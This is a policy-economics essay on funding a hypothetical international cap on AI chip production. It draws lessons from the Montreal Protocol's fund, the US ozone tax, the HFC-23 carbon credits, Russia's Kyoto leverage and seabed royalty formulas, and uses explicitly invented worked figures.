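The illegal plants that inspectors found were small and hidden, and there is no sign that the plants paid to close had reopened. The scheme's weakness was among the foam makers. In the 1990s, more than 1,000 small ones had received no money from the Multilateral Fund, and many had never heard of it. Paying about 50 large companies is much easier than paying and monitoring thousands of small ones.

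A secret chip factory is a smaller worry, because an advanced one costs well over $10 billion and needs ASML's machines. But smuggled chips are hard to find. Scientists could detect CFC-11 in the air from hundreds of kilometres away, even when official reports were wrong, but chips leave no such trace, so an inspector who missed 10,000 of them might never get another chance to find them.

### The American tax on windfall profits

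The CFC limits created scarcity rent in industrialised countries too. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency gave the five American companies that made CFCs free production quotas based on what each had made in 1986. The quotas protected them from new competitors while supply shrank. The agency estimated in 1988 that their windfall could be about $2 billion to $7 billion by the end of the century.

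Congress wanted money to reduce the federal deficit, so it introduced an excise tax on ozone-depleting chemicals from 1 January 1990. The tax began at $1.37 a pound for the most common CFCs, which had been selling for well under a dollar a pound, and reached $5.35 in 1995. The rate was lower for chemicals that did less damage to ozone.

If the quotas alone had raised the price of a pound of CFCs from 60 cents to $2.20 (invented prices), the scarcity rent would have been $1.60. The government would have collected $1.37 of that through the tax, and the producer would have kept 23 cents. The buyer would have paid $2.20 with or without the tax, because the quotas had already fixed the supply.

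American production soon fell well below the quotas, partly because the tax made CFCs expensive and partly because customers knew a ban was coming. Once a quota stops limiting supply, it no longer creates scarcity rent, and a higher tax falls on buyers instead. A levy on chips would have to stay below the scarcity rent to avoid this, which would be hard without an agreed baseline price. The tax also encouraged smuggling, since illegal imports escaped it.

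The tax raised roughly $3 billion in its first five years, more than four times the $670 million that all donors together budgeted for the Multilateral Fund in 1991–96. All of the revenue went to the general federal budget, and Congress set none aside for the fund. The United States paid its contributions, about a quarter of the fund's total, out of ordinary spending.

This is good evidence that a government can tax scarcity rent, at least when a few companies produce the goods. It is also a warning to excluded states, because nobody linked the tax revenue to the international fund, even though both existed at the same time and the country supported the treaty. South Korea did much the same with its chip windfall in 2026. A chip treaty that leaves each producer state to tax its own companies would need to specify how much of the revenue goes abroad.

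### Credits that rewarded pollution

The worst payments to chemical producers came from outside the ozone treaty. Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant, also produce a small amount of HFC-23, which does not harm ozone but is an extremely powerful greenhouse gas. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a carbon-credit scheme set up by the Kyoto Protocol, a factory in a developing country could burn its HFC-23 cheaply and sell the resulting credits to polluters in rich countries.

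The scheme counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. With an invented credit price of $10, the incentive works out like this:

- Making one tonne of HCFC-22 produces about 30 kilograms of HFC-23.
- Burning this earns 351 credits, worth $3,510.
- At 50 cents a credit, burning it costs about $175.
- The profit is over $3,300, which could easily be more than the tonne of HCFC-22 sold for.

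The by-product had become worth more than the product, which Yang says encouraged companies to produce HFC-23 on purpose and burn it for credits. To prevent this, the scheme admitted only older plants and capped the credits at past levels of production. But a 2011 study by Lambert Schneider, which Yang cites, found that some plants produced less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for it.

The sums were much larger than those paid under the ozone treaty. ChinaCSR's *New Project Combines Carbon Emission Reductions And Sustainable Development* (2005) reports a single $930 million contract between the World Bank and two Chinese chemical companies. That is six times what the Multilateral Fund paid China to close its entire CFC industry.

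The Chinese government took 65% of the revenue from HFC-23 credits, but that did not remove the incentive. In the example, the company would keep about $1,230 of the $3,510 and still make over $1,000 after paying to burn the gas.

The European Union, the main buyer, stopped accepting these credits in 2013. Beijing later subsidised some plants to keep burning the gas, but Inside Climate News' *China Just Entered a Major International Climate Agreement* cites an estimate that factories worldwide were still releasing 15,900 tons of HFC-23 a year.

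The ozone treaty now requires its members to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable, and the Multilateral Fund helps developing countries pay for this. TEAP expects the destruction and some planning for HFC plants to need less than $12 million in 2027–29. A payment based on cost is much smaller than one based on the market value of the pollution avoided, and it gives a company little reason to pollute more.

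Checking the results remains hard. Argentina, China, India and Mexico reported producing about 2,900 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2024, but only China reported releasing any. EIA (2025) doubts that the other three released none, because even the best equipment lets some gas escape. At the Kigali meeting in November 2026, governments were still discussing why the atmosphere contains more HFC-23 than reported emissions account for. They asked for further research and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily, but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations.

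A chip fund would create the HFC-23 problem if it paid producers for each chip they chose not to make. Samsung could announce a huge expansion, cancel it and claim payment for the chips it would have made. Fixed payments based on output before the negotiations began would be safer, though a producer that expected the talks could still expand early to raise its payment.

### Where chips differ from CFCs

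China and India could have ruined the ozone treaty by staying out, and they were also poor enough to have a good claim to help. A single grant from the treaty's Multilateral Fund could therefore often secure their consent and compensate them for their losses. With AI chips, Taiwan and the Netherlands have the leverage, but it is countries like Niger that need help, so a chip fund would have to pay for consent and aid separately.

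Smaller developing countries also gained from having China and India on their side. The fund has paid for projects in 144 countries, most of which could never have forced donors to create it. No producer state has a similar reason to bargain for excluded states over chips. China might bargain for them if it wanted their support, but it could also settle for more chips of its own. India has a stronger reason because it is an excluded state itself. Its market gives it some influence, though much less than its expected CFC use gave it in 1990.

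The ozone treaty was also cheap because CFCs had substitutes. Refrigerators could keep food cold with other chemicals, and large chemical companies such as DuPont expected to sell the replacements, so a ban on CFCs also gave them a new market. Under a fabrication cap, no other product could replace AI chips, and ASML would have nothing to sell in place of the machines that chipmakers stopped ordering. Better algorithms would let people do more with each chip, but the governments that wanted the cap might regard that as a way around it.

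The fund could also stop paying for a CFC plant once the company had dismantled it and its customers had switched to substitutes, because the company then had little reason to rebuild. A chip factory under a cap would stay open, keep its engineers and be able to make more chips whenever its government allowed. The cap would need continued consent, so the payments might have to last as long as the cap did.

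## A worked division of chip rents between the two groups

Whether a levy on AI chips could pay for consent, compensation or both depends mainly on how much the cap raises their price. Nobody knows that yet, so every chip price, quantity and loss in the example below is invented. The figures are for one year, and governments are assumed to collect all of the scarcity rent.

### If the price doubles

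Without a cap, the world buys 8 million AI chips at $30,000 each. Each chip costs $15,000 to make, so producers make a profit of $120 billion. A cap of 5 million chips pushes the price up to $60,000, and governments charge a levy of $30,000 a chip.

1. The levy raises $150 billion.
2. Producers still make $15,000 a chip but sell only 5 million, so they earn $75 billion. Their consent price is the difference from $120 billion, or $45 billion.
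3. Companies that make chipmaking machines lose orders because factories stop expanding. Compensating them takes another $20 billion.
4. The fund has $85 billion left.

Buyers lose more than the levy raises. They pay an extra $30,000 on each of the 5 million chips they still buy, or $150 billion in total. They also go without 3 million chips they would have bought at $30,000. Suppose demand is linear, with each $10,000 increase in price cutting sales by a million chips. Those 3 million chips would then have been worth an average of $45,000 to their buyers, who would have gained $15,000 on each. This adds $45 billion, bringing buyers' total loss to $195 billion.

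If excluded states bear a tenth of the buyers' loss, compensating them takes $19.5 billion and leaves $65.5 billion in the fund. A tenth is probably an overestimate, since all states other than the United States and China have only about 18% of computing power by Epoch AI's estimate, and much of that is in Europe and Japan.

Excluded states' wider losses may be larger. At the earlier figure of $600 million a year for each of a hundred countries, they total $60 billion, which the $85 billion would also cover.

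The fund can make payments this large only because it pays the large buyers nothing. Producers, machine makers and buyers together lose $260 billion, and the levy raises $150 billion. American companies would bear most of the $110 billion difference. If the cap works, they would get a safer world in return, but so would everyone else.

### If the price rises by only a third

If buyers are more willing to do without chips, the same cap raises the price only to $40,000. The levy then falls to $10,000 a chip and raises $50 billion. Producers still lose the ordinary profit on 3 million chips, and the machine makers still lose their orders, so their consent still costs $65 billion. The fund is $15 billion short before it pays any excluded state.

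In symbols, let Q₀ be sales without the cap, Q₁ sales under it, ΔP the rise in price, m the producer's ordinary margin and E the machine makers' loss. The fund has something left for excluded states only if

Q₁ × ΔP > (Q₀ − Q₁) × m + E.

The right-hand side does not depend on the price under the cap. With these figures, the levy covers the cost of consent once the price passes $43,000, and also covers the excluded buyers' tenth once the price reaches about $45,000. Below that second price, the levy cannot pay both in full.

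Demand could easily become more responsive to price over time, which would reduce the rents. In the first year of a cap, a company with a half-built data centre will pay almost anything for chips. Five years later it may have better algorithms, older chips still running, and software that needs fewer chips. Growth in demand would increase the rents, but it would also raise the producers' claim. If the world would have bought 12 million chips by then, producers could put their loss at $105 billion.

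The tightness of the cap matters just as much. The next table uses the first case, in which each $10,000 increase in price cuts sales by a million chips, and the assumption that machine makers' losses grow in proportion to the cut in chips.

| Cap (million chips) | Price | Levy ($ billion) | Consent, including machine makers ($ billion) | Excluded buyers' loss ($ billion) | Left over ($ billion) |
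|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $40,000 | 70 | 21.7 | 7.5 | 40.8 |
| 5 | $60,000 | 150 | 65 | 19.5 | 65.5 |
| 4 | $70,000 | 160 | 86.7 | 24 | 49.3 |
| 3 | $80,000 | 150 | 108.3 | 27.5 | 14.2 |
| 2 | $90,000 | 120 | 130 | 30 | −40 |

A moderate cap would easily raise enough money to cover its costs. A cap that cut production by three-quarters would not, even though chips would cost three times as much. People who fear AI most tend to want the tightest limits, which would leave them with the least money to offer others for accepting those limits.

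### What a cheat could earn

A state that secretly made a million extra chips and sold them untaxed at $60,000 each would make a profit of $45,000 per chip, or $45 billion in total. That is as much as the fund would pay all the chipmakers combined for their consent.

If the state sold these chips openly, the price would fall to $50,000 and the state would earn $35 billion. Honest producers would still owe the $30,000 levy, so their margin would drop from $15,000 to $5,000 a chip and their profit from $75 billion to $25 billion. They would soon want a lower levy or permission to make more chips.

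Other producers could make this kind of cheating very difficult. To make a million extra accelerators, Taiwan would need memory from South Korea, photoresist from Japan, and Dutch engineers to service its lithography machines. Each supplier would have to join in, keep quiet and risk its own consent payment, and would presumably want a share of the $45 billion.

The United States is probably the producer best placed to cheat, since it has chip designers, a memory maker and a growing number of advanced factories. It would still need Dutch machines and Japanese materials, but it has more power over those governments than they have over it.

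### Why covering losses may not hold a cap together

Economists have studied this problem mostly through pollution treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, set two tests for a group of countries that signs one:

- The group is profitable if every member does at least as well as it would if nobody cooperated.
- The group is stable if no member would gain by leaving while the others carried on, and no outsider would gain by joining.

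Country i earns Pᵢ(s) as a member of group s and would earn Qᵢ(s∖i) if it left. No country leaves as long as Pᵢ(s) is larger than Qᵢ(s∖i) for every member.

A payment of $45 billion to the chipmakers passes only the first test, which compares the cap with a market without one, where chips sell for $30,000. But a producer that exceeds the cap while the others keep to it can sell chips for $60,000 each.

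Suppose three producer states could each make a million extra chips. The fund would have to offer them $135 billion to match what they could earn by cheating, on top of the $65 billion for lost profits and machine orders. That comes to $200 billion, but the levy raises only $150 billion. If inspectors and suppliers stopped nine attempts in ten, the expected gain from cheating would fall to $4.5 billion a state, and matching it would cost $13.5 billion. Spending on inspection could therefore save the fund much more than it cost.

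Carraro and Siniscalco's earlier paper, *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (1993), shows that stable groups exist but usually include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Members can enlarge the group by paying others out of the gains from cooperation, and under some schemes every country ends up joining. But the payers must be committed to staying. Otherwise a country could pay its neighbour to stop polluting, then leave and enjoy the cleaner air without contributing further.

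The levy on chips falls mainly on buyers, whose governments might become unwilling to keep paying it once the producers had signed. Collecting it when the chips leave the factory would help, because a buyer's government could not stop paying without giving up the chips.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, was more pessimistic, concluding that such treaties can do little when many countries share a resource. Small groups do better, and FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* gives the example of the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which involved only four countries. Under the original 1911 version, the United States and Russia gave Canada and Japan a share of their sealskins in return for an end to hunting at sea, which was a consent payment in kind. A chip cap needs five producer states and probably China, so in size it looks more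 like the seal treaty than a climate treaty. Excluded states far outnumber the producers, but the cap does not depend on all of them.

Carraro and Siniscalco also suggest tying a treaty to a benefit that members can keep from outsiders, such as shared technology. Access to frontier AI models would suit this purpose. But they found that this can split countries into three groups: those that cooperate, those that prefer to stay out, and those that want to join but can't, because the members do better by limiting membership. If members of a chip cap had a right to buy chips from a fixed supply, each new member would leave fewer chips for the rest. An excluded state might then be shut out of the agreement as well as the chip market.

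A later paper, *Optimal transfers and participation decisions in international environmental agreements*, by Carraro, Eyckmans and Finus, looks for transfers that would make the most beneficial agreement self-enforcing. The basic idea is to give each member what it could get by leaving, then share out whatever remains. A producer that could do well outside the group gets a large payment before any sharing begins, while Niger, which would gain very little by leaving, depends on how the members divide the remainder.

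*Sticks and Carrots for the Design of International Climate Agreements with Renegotiations* (Weikard and Dellink, 2008) finds that this kind of rule stops being the best one when governments can renegotiate. Members of a long chip cap would almost certainly want to renegotiate as chips and algorithms improved.

### Buying out production

The fund could also buy up production outside the agreement. Harstad (2012), in *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy*, considers a group of countries trying to limit climate change alone. When the group burns less fuel, the world price falls and other countries burn more, and when it mines less, the price rises and other countries mine more. Harstad proposes that the group buy foreign deposits and leave them in the ground. Once countries have made all the trades they want, the group can reach the best outcome just by limiting its own supply.

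For chips, the timing of the purchase would matter a lot. Suppose a factory outside the agreement could make 100,000 chips a year at a cost of $35,000 each. At the uncapped price of $30,000 it would lose money, so its owner might sell it cheaply. Once the cap had raised the price to $60,000, the factory could make a profit of $2.5 billion a year, and the owner would ask for much more.

Harstad's idea is hard to apply to chip factories for two reasons. First, his result depends on a working market in deposits, and no such market exists for advanced chip factories. His working paper, *Buy coal?*, warns that a single deal between two countries may happen too often or too seldom. Second, a country that is paid for one factory can build another, which it can't do with a coal seam.

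Lithography machines would be a better purchase, because only ASML makes the most advanced ones. If the fund bought the machines that ASML would otherwise have sold to new factories and kept them in storage, the $20 billion for lost orders would also buy out future chip production. However, it might be hard to justify to taxpayers why the fund owned many very expensive machines that it could never use. Paying ASML not to build them would be cheaper, because it would save the cost of the parts.

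### What a pivotal state can ask for

A pivotal state has no reason to settle for having its losses covered, since that leaves it no better off than before. In the first case, $85 billion remains after the fund has covered everyone's lost profits. That money exists only if every pivotal state agrees, so each can ask for a share. If the five producer states divided it equally, each would get $17 billion more than it had lost, and excluded states would get nothing.

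The producers might not get that far, because one that refuses to sign also gives up its own payment and whatever safety it expects from the cap. A threat to wreck the agreement is more convincing from a government that thinks the danger of AI is exaggerated than from one that is frightened of it, so the least worried producer would probably get the best terms.

### Russia and the Kyoto Protocol

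Russia held this kind of power over the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–12. The treaty could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon emissions. The United States, with about a third of those emissions, pulled out in 2001. Bernard, Paltsev and colleagues (2003), in *Russia's Role in the Kyoto Protocol*, explain that once the European Union and Japan had ratified, Russia was the only remaining country whose share, 16.4%, was large enough to bring the treaty into force. They expected concern for the environment to have little effect on Russia's decision.

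Russia had very little to lose by ratifying, apart from some income if the treaty lowered the price of oil and gas. Its target allowed it to emit as much as in 1990, and its economy had since collapsed. The UNFCCC's *Final compilation and accounting report for the Russian Federation* (2016) shows that Russia had allowances for 16.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the five years and emitted 11.2 billion. Russia could sell the surplus of 5.4 billion tonnes, which critics called "hot air", to countries that missed their targets.

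Negotiators had agreed to Russia's target four years before the American withdrawal, which gave Russia a veto but also removed the biggest likely buyer of its allowances. Bernard and colleagues estimated that Russia could gain anywhere from almost nothing to billions of dollars. Other studies they cite found that Russia and Ukraine would do best by selling only about half of their surplus allowances, to keep the price up.

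Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol in late 2004. That September, AFP's *Russian could net 10-bln-dollar windfall from Kyoto* (2004) reported an estimate from Point Carbon, a consultancy, that Russia could earn up to $10 billion by 2012. Money was probably not the only attraction, since in May the European Union had agreed to terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said this would help the treaty's chances.

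Most of the sales never happened. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that only nine of the 36 countries that fully participated emitted more than their targets allowed. The treaty's surplus allowances came to 2.2 billion tonnes a year, far more than those nine needed, and most of Russia's went unsold.

Poor countries got much less from the same treaty. Its members took 2% of the credits from most projects under the Clean Development Mechanism, the scheme that also rewarded factories for burning HFC-23. They sold these credits to pay for climate adaptation in developing countries. Shishlov and colleagues estimated that the mechanism cut emissions by 0.3 billion tonnes a year. Over five years, 2% of that is 30 million tonnes, and Russia's surplus was about 180 times as large. The levy has raised roughly $200 million, a fiftieth of what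 Point Carbon thought Russia might earn.

The comparison makes Russia's gain look too large, because Russia's figure is an estimate while the Adaptation Fund's is money it received. Even so, the treaty offered far more to the country that could block it than to the countries that climate change would hurt most. The levy also applied only to credits from projects in developing countries, so until 2012 a country selling surplus allowances paid nothing towards adaptation. A chip treaty could repeat this mistake by taxing the chips that excluded states buy while exempting a producer's special quota.

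Paying a producer with permits could also weaken the cap. If South Korea accepted the cap in return for permits for an extra million chips, it could make the chips or sell the right to someone else, and the effective cap would be 6 million. Kyoto's surplus permits did less damage than they might have because its members as a group would have met their targets without them, but scarce chips at $60,000 would certainly find buyers.

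Such permits are also hard to take back. Before the 2009 Copenhagen climate talks, the Dutch environmental research agency PBL concluded that other countries could cancel the surplus against Russia's wishes, but that Russia might then leave the treaty.

Governments had an alternative to paying Russia. *What if the Russians don't ratify?* (Berk and den Elzen, 2004) examines ways to save the agreement without Russia and finds that some might cut emissions further because they avoided the surplus. The other members could have replaced the ratification rule that gave Russia its veto, but Taiwan's veto comes from its factories, which would take many years to replace.

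### Dividing a fund by population and income

Excluded states would also have to agree on how to divide their share. Payments based on incremental cost would give Niger almost nothing. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining outside national waters, has studied another approach. A UN treaty requires it to share mining royalties fairly, with particular regard for developing countries. It has no royalties to share yet because commercial mining hasn't begun.

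The International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Sea Mining* (2022) compares three formulas. The simplest multiplies a country's share of the population by an income weight, which is the average income per head divided by the country's own. Another version adds a floor and a ceiling. The third, called the geometric mean formula, takes a square root:

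share of country i = √(wᵢ × pᵢ) ÷ the sum of √(w × p) for all countries,

where p is the population share and w is the income weight. If two countries are equally rich and one has a hundred times as many people, it gets a hundred times as much money under the simple formula and ten times as much under the geometric mean formula.

Here is what some countries would get if the fund divided $19.5 billion using the shares that the authority calculated:

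| Country | Share of population | Simple formula | Geometric mean formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 20.51% | 27.72% ($5.4 billion) | 7.23% ($1.4 billion) |
| DR Congo | 1.25% | about 6.5% ($1.3 billion) | 3.50% ($680 million) |
| China | 21.23% | 5.90% ($1.2 billion) | 3.34% ($650 million) |
| Somalia | 0.22% | 5.41% ($1.1 billion) | 3.19% ($620 million) |
| Tuvalu | under 0.01% | under 0.001% (under $200,000) | 0.0125% ($2.4 million) |

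(The authority's own table gives DR Congo 0.10% under the simple formula. That looks like a misprint, because the population and income figures beside it imply about 6.5%.)

The authority found that the geometric mean formula produced the least inequality between countries, but the formula would divide the money much less equally between people. India would get about $1 per person, Somalia more than $40 and Tuvalu more than $200, although Tuvalu's income per person is nearly three times India's. India would have good reason to object, and it is one of the few excluded states with enough influence to get its way.

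A chip fund would need to leave out China and the producers, which would raise everyone else's share. Either formula would solve the Niger problem. With round figures of 25 million people and $600 a head for Niger, and 55 million people and $2,000 a head for Kenya, Niger would get about 1.5 times as much as Kenya under the simple formula and 1.2 times as much under the other one. But these payments would depend on poverty and population, not on what either country loses from the cap. Kenya has more plans for computing power, so it could fairly object that it was losing more than Niger but getting less.

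Agreeing on a formula can take decades. The seabed treaty dates from 1982, but the International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026) shows members still discussing, in July 2026, whether a proposed Common Heritage Fund should distribute money directly or indirectly, and whether to put conditions on how states use the money. They can wait because there is nothing to distribute yet. A chip levy would raise billions in its first year, and if excluded states had not agreed on a formula by then, producers would have an excuse to withhold those states' share.

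### Who gets paid first

The fund could pay producers first, pay excluded states first, or give each group a fixed percentage. The table shows the payments under each design for a cap of 5 million chips at three prices. The fixed split gives 60% to producers and machine makers and 40% to excluded states. Each pair lists the producers' figure first, in billions of dollars.

| Price | Levy | Losses to cover | Producers first | Excluded states first | Fixed split |
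|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 150 | 65 and 19.5 | 65 and 19.5 | 65 and 19.5 | 90 and 60 |
| $45,000 | 75 | 65 and 9.75 | 65 and 9.75 | 65 and 9.75 | 45 and 30 |
| $40,000 | 50 | 65 and 6.5 | 50 and 0 | 43.5 and 6.5 | 30 and 20 |

At $60,000, the first two designs also leave $65.5 billion unallocated. The order of payment matters only when the levy can't cover both groups' losses.

Paying producers first makes the cap most likely to last through a bad year, but it also gives producers a reason to exaggerate their claims, because every extra billion comes out of what is left for excluded states. The seabed plans would similarly use royalties first to cover the authority's administrative costs, its own mining company and aid to developing countries whose mineral exports suffer from seabed mining. Other states would share the remainder.

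Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet (2026), in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, estimate that with six seabed mines open, the average African country would receive $344,000 a year in 2028–30 and the average Pacific island state $46,000. They criticise the plans for guaranteeing no minimum. Greenpeace, which opposes the mining, commissioned their work. The sums are tiny mainly because mining companies would keep 98% of the revenue in those years, so changing the order of payment would not raise them much. A levy that took all the scarcity rent on chips would provide far more money to divide.

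If the fund pays excluded states first, they get their $6.5 billion even at $40,000, and the producers' shortfall grows from $15 billion to $21.5 billion. That might be enough to make a pivotal state leave. If the cap then collapsed, the payments would stop, though chips would become cheap again. But the producers would be $15 billion short even if they were paid first. A producer that would accept that shortfall might well accept the larger one, particularly if it had other reasons to stay, such as promised access to frontier models.

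The fixed split does worst in this test. At $45,000 the levy could cover both groups' losses, but producers get $20 billion less than they have lost, while excluded states get about three times their loss as buyers. Raising the producers' share to 87% would cover their loss at $45,000, but at $60,000 it would give them $130 billion, twice what they had lost. Under a fixed split nobody has to prove a loss every year, but both groups have a reason to want whatever cap raises the most money. With the demand in the first case, that cap would be 4 million chips, even if safety required a cap of 2 million.

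A reserve would make the order of payment less important. The surplus from one year at $60,000 would cover the whole shortfall for three years at $40,000. The International Seabed Authority has considered a fund that would smooth payments this way. A reserve would not help if the price never rose above $40,000. Governments that wanted the cap would then have to find $21.5 billion a year from their own budgets to keep both promises. Seven years of that would cost about as much as South Korea expects to hold in its future response fund in 2027.
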